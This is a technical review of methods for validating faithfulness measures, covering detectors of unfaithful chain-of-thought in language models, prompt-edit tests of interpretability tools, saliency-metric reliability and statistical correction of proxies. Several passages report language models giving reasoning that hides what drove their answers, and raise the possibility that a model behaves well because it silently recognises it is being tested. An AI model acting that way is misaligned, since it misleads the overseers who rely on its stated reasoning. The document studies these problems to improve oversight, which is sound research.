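| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.809 | 0.545 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.797 | 0.665 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.739 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.716 | 0.535 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.617 | 0.534 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.600 | 0.548 |
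| DeepSeek-R1-0528, 8B | 0.558 | 0.473 |

In the two models tested on both sets, detectors scored slightly higher on the hint-induced set (0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen) than on the instructed set, although Angdembay and colleagues call the instructed set the easiest to classify. More of the performance on the hint-induced set had simple explanations. Surface features alone reached 0.626 for Llama and 0.703 for Qwen, and a classifier trained on the text reached 0.611 and 0.751. A detector given only the question reached 0.646 and 0.664, because the faithful examples came from problems the model had solved and the unfaithful ones from problems it had failed.

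### Transfer to the human labels

The next table shows the detectors' AUC on the human-annotated examples, averaged over all the layers of the model.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Wrong answers | 0.431 | – |
| Instructed | Correct answers | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Hint-induced, maths | Wrong answers | 0.616 | 0.484 |
| Hint-induced, maths | Correct answers | 0.555 | 0.425 |

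Only Llama's 0.616 was statistically significant (p = 0.034 after correction for the two main tests). Qwen's detector also transferred to wrong answers when the hint-induced examples came from logic questions, but the AUC was 0.553 and the p-value of 0.046 is uncorrected. Llama's detector didn't transfer from the logic questions. With the instructed examples, neither model's detector transferred.

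Llama's result probably doesn't come from the difficulty of the problems or the wording of the reasoning. A detector trained on the questions alone scored 0.413 on the annotated wrong answers, and one trained on the reasoning text scored 0.476. Oddly, the hint-induced examples all end in correct answers but helped only with wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning may not have produced the answer in either case, but they haven't identified what the two cases have in common.

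The hint-induced labels are also noisy. The models' answers varied between attempts, and Llama solved 59% of the problems in its unfaithful examples on a fresh attempt without the hint. Some of its answers may therefore have changed by chance, and the reasoning it gave for them may have been honest. When Angdembay and colleagues kept only the 47 problems that Llama failed on two further attempts, the transfer was about as strong (0.596) but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078).

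The human labels are also a proxy. In the instructed set, the answer came before the reasoning, but we can't be confident that it did in any annotated example. A detector trained on instructed examples might fail to transfer because justifying an answer on request differs from what models do unprompted, or because the annotators were marking something else, such as skipped steps. The experiment shows that instructed examples can't replace these annotated ones, but not which set better represents unfaithfulness in general.

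Angdembay and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Researchers should check what labels mean against the raw data. The documentation of FaithCoT-Bench had swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers, and its maintainers corrected this in July 2026.
- They should test whether detectors trained on constructed examples also work on annotated ones before using the constructed examples as a proxy.
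- They should report how well surface features and the question alone predict the labels, next to the detector's own score.

They also used both the annotated and the hint-induced examples to check a common removal test for reasoning. The test deletes one step at a time and averages the change in the probability of the answer. A large change supposedly indicates faithful reasoning. Against the human labels, the test's AUC was 0.349, so it tended to rank unfaithful reasoning as more faithful. On the hint-induced maths examples, its AUC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This is probably because a model that can solve a problem can recover from a missing step, while a model generating an argument for an answer it couldn't have reached depends on every step. The hint-induced result is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the faithful examples in that set came from problems the model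 could solve. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar reversal when comparing two models, in which removing the reasoning changed the more faithful model's answers less than the other's.

### Editing the prompt to find causes

Researchers use hints to test whether a model discloses a cause that they planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number by the first value, rounds down and adds the second. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly described the results as running from "min" to "max". When the parameters were called "a" and "b" instead, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names evidently caused it.

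An automated pipeline finds such cases by sampling 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating model picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and the pipeline measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. An edit counts as a cause if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if the change is no more than 15 points. These labels come from running the target model, so they don't depend on the investigator's theory, although another language model decides whether each response shows the behaviour.

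In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) also score explanations by running the target model on edited inputs. They warn that on familiar datasets a predictor may succeed through prior knowledge of the task, whether or not the explanation describes the model accurately.

Karvonen and colleagues used the edits to test three tools for interpreting a model's activations. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders list the active features with their machine-written labels. A predictor model read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma-3-27B.

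| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| + activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| + natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| + sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors. The result was the same for a second target model, and also when the researchers restored the edits that their quality filters had removed.

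The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect. These descriptions tended to make Opus predict that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

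A faithful tool can score badly on this test. If it accurately reports that the model is representing "minimum" and "maximum", a predictor that has already read the code learns nothing new. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change activations, because using one would be close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess.

The models' own explanations were no more reliable. The researchers trained two models to explain their behaviour using the pipeline's findings. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

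The pipeline also found unfaithful chain-of-thought reasoning on a prompt with no planted hint. The prompt asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was moved to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

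### When no experiment can give the answer

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the effect of a prompt edit has no practical use in itself, because anyone who can run the target model can test the edit directly. Developers need interpretability tools most for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so in writing, that it was being tested.

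Karvonen and colleagues argue that the best available option is a proxy with clear ground truth where the task, as in the real cases, is to explain why an unusual behaviour happened. If a tool gets better at the proxy, developers may have more reason to trust it where they can't check it. Failure on the proxy is a bad sign for the harder cases.

The main weakness they acknowledge is that prompt edits can test only some kinds of cause. The proxy is informative only to the extent that these overlap with the causes people use interpretability tools to find. They see some reason for optimism because many of the edits change how the model internally interprets its input, such as which meaning it assigns to an ambiguous sentence.

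The overlap may be smallest for the kind of question that motivates the proxy. In earlier studies, similar tools did help uncover behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such training often leaves a concept in the activations that is absent from the prompt, which makes the concept easy to notice. A model's unwritten suspicion that it is being tested might stand out in the same way, whereas the parameter names in the code example were already in the prompt.

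## How to test a proxy before relying on it

Researchers found most of the faults in these proxies when they compared the proxy with a second measurement. Before relying on a score, they can check whether it is consistent, which other measures it agrees with, what claim about the model it tests, and how far it departs from a measurement they trust.

### Agreement between images and between tests

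Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed statistics that psychologists use to check the reliability of their tests. They trained one convolutional network to 86% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They computed maps for all 10,000 test images with four saliency methods: sensitivity (the size of the gradient), gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP. They also included an edge detector, which does not use the network.

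They scored the maps with three removal tests. Two of these change up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels, one after another, and average the fall in the network's confidence. With L for the number of pixels changed:

average drop = sum over k from 1 to L of [ p(x) − p(x with k pixels changed) ] / (L + 1)

A good map produces a large drop in the model's output when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, and a small drop when the least relevant are replaced first. The one-pixel test changes 100 randomly chosen pixels separately and correlates each drop with the relevance the map gave to that pixel. In every test, Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

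They treated each image as a rater who ranks the maps, and measured agreement between the images by Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means that the methods rank the same on every image, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. With two methods and many images, alpha is (2w − 1)², where w is the share of images on which one method wins. Winning on 75% of images gives an alpha of 0.25, and reaching 0.65 requires winning on about 90%.

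| Test | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

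No test came close to 0.65. The edge detector raised several of the values because its rank was more consistent than the real methods' ranks.

A low alpha means that the average ranking is a poor guide to which map is better for the next image, which matters to someone who has to act on a single explanation. The average scores were still stable, with very narrow confidence intervals over 10,000 images.

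Low agreement between images can reflect real differences in faithfulness rather than measurement error. One method may be more faithful on frogs and another on ships, in which case even a perfect test would have a low alpha. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with raters is imperfect. Scoring the same map several times, for example with new random colours, would check reliability more directly.

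They also correlated the scores that different tests gave to the same method's maps, using Spearman's rank correlation across the images.

| Pair of tests | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time and most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
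| Most relevant first, random colours and average colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Even the choice of replacement colour changed the results noticeably. The middle row looks better than it is, because two tests that agreed would have a negative correlation. A good map produces a large drop in the network's confidence when the most relevant pixels change first and a small drop when the least relevant do. If Tomsett and colleagues used the raw scores, the 0.77 for DeepSHAP means that the maps that looked best on one test tended to look worst on the other. A likely reason is that, on some images, the network's confidence drops easily whichever pixels change first.

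### Why the removal tests disagreed

The overall rankings also reversed when the order of replacement changed. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input did best with the average colour and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input came last. A test that ranks an edge detector at the top has an obvious validity problem, even without ground truth.

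Tomsett and colleagues identify two causes. Edge-like maps give low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and painting these areas with the average colour removes little information. Painting a whole edge with the average colour changes its contrast but leaves it visible. Together, these effects help edge-like maps when the least relevant pixels are painted over first and hurt them when the most relevant pixels are painted over first.

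The other cause is negative relevance. Gradient × input and DeepSHAP can mark pixels as evidence against the chosen class, and the least-relevant-first test removes those pixels first. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but it was already above 0.99 for 59% of the images and could hardly rise further. Both methods did worse than a random order on the full set but better than random on the 1,600 images with confidence of at most 0.8.

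Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset, and they say their results show only that such tests *can* be unreliable. They advise researchers to run the same checks on their own model and data, and not to depend on a single test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting explanations, similarly recommends using several diverse metrics and reporting where they disagree.

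### Consistent scores that are invalid

Tomsett and colleagues wrote that a reliable measure isn't necessarily valid. For example, the number of bright pixels in a map is perfectly repeatable but doesn't measure faithfulness. Later results from Fresz and colleagues include a less obvious example.

They built grids of four photographs, two from a target class and two from other classes, and computed maps for VGG11 and ResNet50. Their precision score is the share of positive credit that falls on the target photographs, as in the grid pointing game. Some saliency methods also give negative credit, which allowed further scores, such as:

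sensitivity = positive credit on the target photographs / all credit there, ignoring signs

specificity = negative credit on the other photographs / all credit there, ignoring signs

They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each score ranked four methods: B-cos (a network designed to produce its own maps), Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP. The table gives the values for ResNet50.

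| Photographs in the grid | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Fresz and colleagues say the assumption behind grid scores probably fails for the two dog breeds, which share many features. Yet sensitivity and specificity were most consistent for those breeds.

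The signs of the credit probably explain this. B-cos assigns almost no negative credit, so its sensitivity is high and its specificity low on any photograph. Integrated Gradients assigns about equal amounts of positive and negative credit, so it scores near 0.5 on both measures. A ranking based on these proportions will be nearly the same for every image, even if it is unrelated to where the evidence is.

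Fresz and colleagues conclude that their scores are reliable in most cases. That conclusion is generous for VGG11 by the 0.65 standard. On the ImageNet grids, VGG11's alpha was 0.67 for specificity but only 0.52 to 0.62 for precision, sensitivity, accuracy and the F1 score. They also point out that a method could get a perfect score by giving all its credit to one pixel of a target photograph, even though that explanation would be useless.

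### Convergent and discriminant evidence

To find out what a consistent score measures, researchers can compare it with other scores in Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix. For explanations, the matrix could cross two properties, faithfulness and plausibility, with two methods of measurement, overlap scores and experiments with people:

- Faithfulness by overlap: how well a map matches the regions whose removal changes the model's output.
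- Plausibility by overlap: how well the map matches an outline drawn by a person.
- Faithfulness by experiment: how well people predict the model's behaviour on altered images after seeing the map.
- Plausibility by experiment: how convincing people find the map.

The matrix below contains invented correlations between these scores across a set of maps. The diagonal gives each score's reliability, which is the correlation between two repeated measurements of that score.

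| | Faithfulness, overlap | Plausibility, overlap | Faithfulness, experiment | Plausibility, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, overlap | (0.90) | | | |
| Plausibility, overlap | 0.30 | (0.95) | | |
| Faithfulness, experiment | **0.55** | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Plausibility, experiment | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.35 | (0.85) |

The bold values, which are the convergent evidence, should be well above zero and should exceed the correlations between different properties, including those measured by the same method (0.30 and 0.35). This matrix meets both conditions.

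If the two overlap scores had instead correlated at 0.70 and the two faithfulness scores at 0.20, the overlap scores would mostly reflect their shared method, as the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty did.

Random errors in two scores are uncorrelated, so the highest correlation to expect between the scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the two faithfulness scores, that is √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.85. The observed 0.55 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65 (0.55 / 0.85) between error-free versions of the scores.

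The matrix can't prove that two agreeing measures are right, because they may share an error the researcher hasn't thought of. It also requires several measures of each property, and there is no fixed threshold for how much lower the unwanted correlations should be. An experiment that changes only one property gives stronger discriminant evidence. For example, isolating the parts of a bird classifier made its explanations more faithful but didn't change their agreement with keypoints.

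### A statistical test for the discriminant half

Coston argues that simply comparing correlations is too weak a test, because it doesn't control how often a bad measure passes. Coston's test instead starts by assuming that the measure fails. It converts the algorithm's score into a probability separately for each outcome, then compares the prediction errors.

In the law-school example, a model trained to hide applicants' race failed the test, even though its predictions correlated more strongly with three measures of academic success (0.14 to 0.21) than with race (0.10). It would have passed if Coston had skipped the separate conversion for each outcome.

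Even after the conversion, how common an outcome is can still affect the result. In these data, 93% of applicants were white, so a score with no information about anyone would convert to a 93% chance of being white for every applicant, which is a small error for most of them. The same score would convert to about a 50% chance of above-median grades, which is a large error for everyone. A harmless score could therefore fail when one value of the unwanted outcome is much more common than the other. An ordinary model without the adjustment for race raises a clearer concern, because it separated white from non-white applicants with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for the measures of success.

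Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive because the sample may be too small. Passing the test doesn't show that the acceptable outcomes were good stand-ins for the intended one. Researchers could apply the same logic to detectors of unfaithful reasoning, with wrong answers as the unwanted outcome.

### A matrix for explanations of language models

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applied these checks to scores for concepts inside language models. It used 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

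Their faithfulness scores measure how much the model's output changes after a small push towards a concept or after the concept is completely removed. They measured this using, for example, the change in the training loss or in the score of the predicted word. These scores show how much a concept matters to the output, which isn't quite the same as whether an explanation of the concept is accurate.

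Their readability scores measure the similarity among either the words that activate a concept or the words it promotes. They also included Bills and colleagues' score, in which a language model predicts activations from a written label.

Li and colleagues first checked three kinds of reliability:

| Check | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | Score every concept twice and correlate the results | The language-model score fell below their minimum of 0.9 |
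| Subset consistency | Compare the scores across ten batches of text | One faithfulness score and two readability scores based on word co-occurrence fell below 0.9 |
| Agreement between raters | Correlate three people's readability ratings | Kendall's tau of 0.73 to 0.79 |

They dropped the four failing scores. Most of the others passed the test-retest check automatically, because they always give the same result for the same text.

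The result for the language-model score seems to conflict with Chanin's finding that automated labelling scores hardly varied between repetitions, but Chanin compared repeated averages for a whole autoencoder, while Li and colleagues compared repeated scores for individual concepts. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, so a score may be reliable enough to compare two autoencoders but too noisy to tell whether a particular label is good.

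Next, Li and colleagues compared the automatic readability scores with the human ratings. For the words that activate a concept, the best automatic score had a Kendall correlation of 0.56 with the ratings. The language-model score had nearly the same correlation (0.54), even though it was noisy enough to fail the reliability check. Averaging several repetitions might have improved it. For the words a concept promotes, the language-model score's correlation with the ratings was only 0.09.

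In the matrix, the faithfulness scores had an average correlation of about 0.5 with one another and correlations of 0.0 to 0.3 with the readability scores. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of score measure different properties. The pattern was similar in other layers and in GPT-2.

The evidence that the faithfulness scores measure faithfulness is weaker. All of them disturb the same activations and record the effect on the output, so part of the 0.5 agreement between them may come from the shared method. Scores that used the same kind of disturbance or the same measure of change agreed more closely than the rest, as we would expect if the method contributed to the agreement. An independent comparison would need something like planted concepts.

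The matrix also shows that "readability" covers two things, since scores for the activating words and scores for the promoted words correlated at less than 0.15. Averaging them into one readability figure would hide the difference.

### Three criteria with different winners

Low agreement doesn't always mean that one of the measures is bad, because they may test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues demonstrate this with three established criteria. Two of them are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the removal scores from ERASER. The third, infidelity, takes an explanation's importance values as predictions of how much the output will change:

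infidelity = average of (predicted drop in score − actual drop in score)²

In their example, a model has four features that can be on or off, and its score is 20 when all are on. Turning off a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three explanations of the same output. The last two columns use only the two highest-ranked features of each explanation.

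| Explanation | Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. A scores best on infidelity because it gives the exact effect of turning off each feature, but it has the worst sufficiency because features 1 and 2 on their own support a score of only 1. B scores best on sufficiency because features 2 and 3 on their own support a score of 7. C scores best on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 causes the largest drop, leaving a score of 1. The example contains no noise or unnatural inputs, so better measurement wouldn't remove the disagreement between the metrics.

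Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons. They describe eight published criteria in these terms, five of which are shown in the table.

| Criterion | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the features | The drop matches the prediction | Average |
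| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | Larger drops for groups with more total importance | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The explanation's features removed | The score falls | Single comparison |
| Average drop, most relevant first | Growing groups of top-ranked features altered | The score falls | Average |
| Sufficiency | Everything else removed | The score stays high | Single comparison |

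All five criteria are removal or perturbation tests, so deciding to use a removal test doesn't settle how to replace a human label. The evaluator still has to decide whether the explanation claims that the model needed certain features, that those features were enough, or that changing them would have a particular effect. A list of highlighted words could mean any of these. The decision also affects how to read a multitrait-multimethod matrix, because a low correlation between sufficiency and comprehensiveness counts against one of them only if both are supposed to test the same claim.

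Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one idea of faithfulness and differ only in how they specify it. This follows partly from their framework, which admits only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs and so excludes ROAR, which retrains the model. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject the criteria's shared idea of faithfulness.

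### Choosing a claim for a purpose

How an explanation will be used can settle some of these choices. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons given in a notice of credit refusal. The procedure compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile. It divides the difference among the factors by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change, then reports the factors with the largest shares.

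A reference profile close to the approval threshold is fairly easy to justify, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should help the applicant to qualify. The procedure allows such a profile, although the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

Factors that act together are harder to treat. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure gives 2 points to each of the combined factors, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either combined factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed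 factor. If the record of credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite problem. If either of two faults is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, but their analysis gives evaluators a practical first step: write down what the explanation is supposed to claim before choosing a score.

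### Correcting a proxy with a gold subset

Once researchers have chosen a trusted measure, they can use it on a small sample to correct a cheap proxy. Suppose that a proxy passes 80% of 10,000 explanations. Auditors apply the trusted measure to a random 200 of them. In this gold subset, the proxy passes 79% and the trusted measure 61%, so the proxy is 18 points too generous. Then:

corrected rate = proxy rate overall − (proxy rate in the subset − trusted rate in the subset)

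= 80% − (79% − 61%) = 62%

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea from averages to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. Their method gives valid confidence intervals however inaccurate the proxy is. With n audited cases and N cases in total, the standard error for a rate is:

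standard error = √[ variance of (proxy − trusted) / n + variance of proxy / N ]

Here each verdict counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The formula treats the audited cases and the large set as separate samples, which makes little difference when the audit covers only 2% of the cases.

The standard error depends on how often the two measures disagree about individual cases, so the pass rates alone don't determine it. The proxy passed 158 of the 200 cases and the trusted measure passed 122, but different numbers of disagreements could produce those totals. The trusted measure alone would give an estimate of 61% with a standard error of 3.4 points.

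| Passed only by the proxy | Passed only by the trusted measure | Standard error of the corrected rate | With the best weight on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 44 | 8 | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 56 | 20 | 4.2 points | 3.4 points |

In the first row, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 67%. In the second, the 10,000 proxy labels do not improve on the audit alone, and in the third they make the estimate worse. The uncorrected estimate of 80% is 18 points too high, but its standard error is only 0.4 points, so it looks far more precise than any of these estimates.

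*PPI++* (2023) avoids the loss in the third row by using the data to choose how much weight the proxy gets, so a poor proxy has little influence. A weight of 0 ignores the proxy, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction.

The same formula gives the number of audits a researcher needs. To estimate the rate to within 3 points with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 1,015 audited cases using the trusted measure alone, but only about 680 when also using the proxy from the first row. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning these samples. It warns that researchers who treat predicted labels as gold-standard will plan samples that are too small.

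The basic method assumes that the audited cases come from the same population as the rest. If auditors pick the explanations that look suspicious, the 18-point correction won't apply to the others. Researchers also shouldn't tune the proxy on the gold subset, because the proxy would then look more accurate on those cases than it is on the rest.

A correction estimated for one saliency method may be wrong for another. In the earlier pointing-game example, the score of the method that always marks the object should be corrected by minus 30 points, and that of the perfectly faithful method by plus 30. Applying the first correction to the second method would lower its score from 70% to 40%. Comparing methods therefore requires audited cases for each of them.

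The correction also doesn't identify the individual errors. It estimates that about 6,200 of the 10,000 explanations would pass the trusted measure, but a user looking at one of the 8,000 that passed the proxy doesn't know whether that explanation is sound.

### When the trusted measure is wrong

The guarantee from Angelopoulos and colleagues concerns the average of the trusted measure, whatever that measure is. Suppose the auditors in the example were radiologists who judged whether each heatmap made anatomical sense. The corrected 62% would then be a good estimate of how many heatmaps radiologists find sensible, which is plausibility. If only 45% of the heatmaps were faithful, the proxy's total error would be:

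proxy rate − faithful rate = (proxy rate − trusted rate) + (trusted rate − faithful rate)

35 points = 18 points + 17 points

The correction removes the 18 points of label error but not the other 17. Auditing all 10,000 heatmaps would not remove those 17 points either, and would only make the wrong figure more precise. Replacing the radiologists with a removal test could have the same problem, for instance if the test measured whether the highlighted pixels were enough for the prediction when users needed to know whether the model depended on them.

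To estimate the remaining gap, researchers need cases where the ground truth is known by construction, such as models that must use a planted feature. They can apply the trusted measure to explanations of those models and count its errors. The gap may be different for the models they want to study. Similarly, detectors trained on constructed examples of unfaithful reasoning mostly failed to recognise the examples that human annotators marked.
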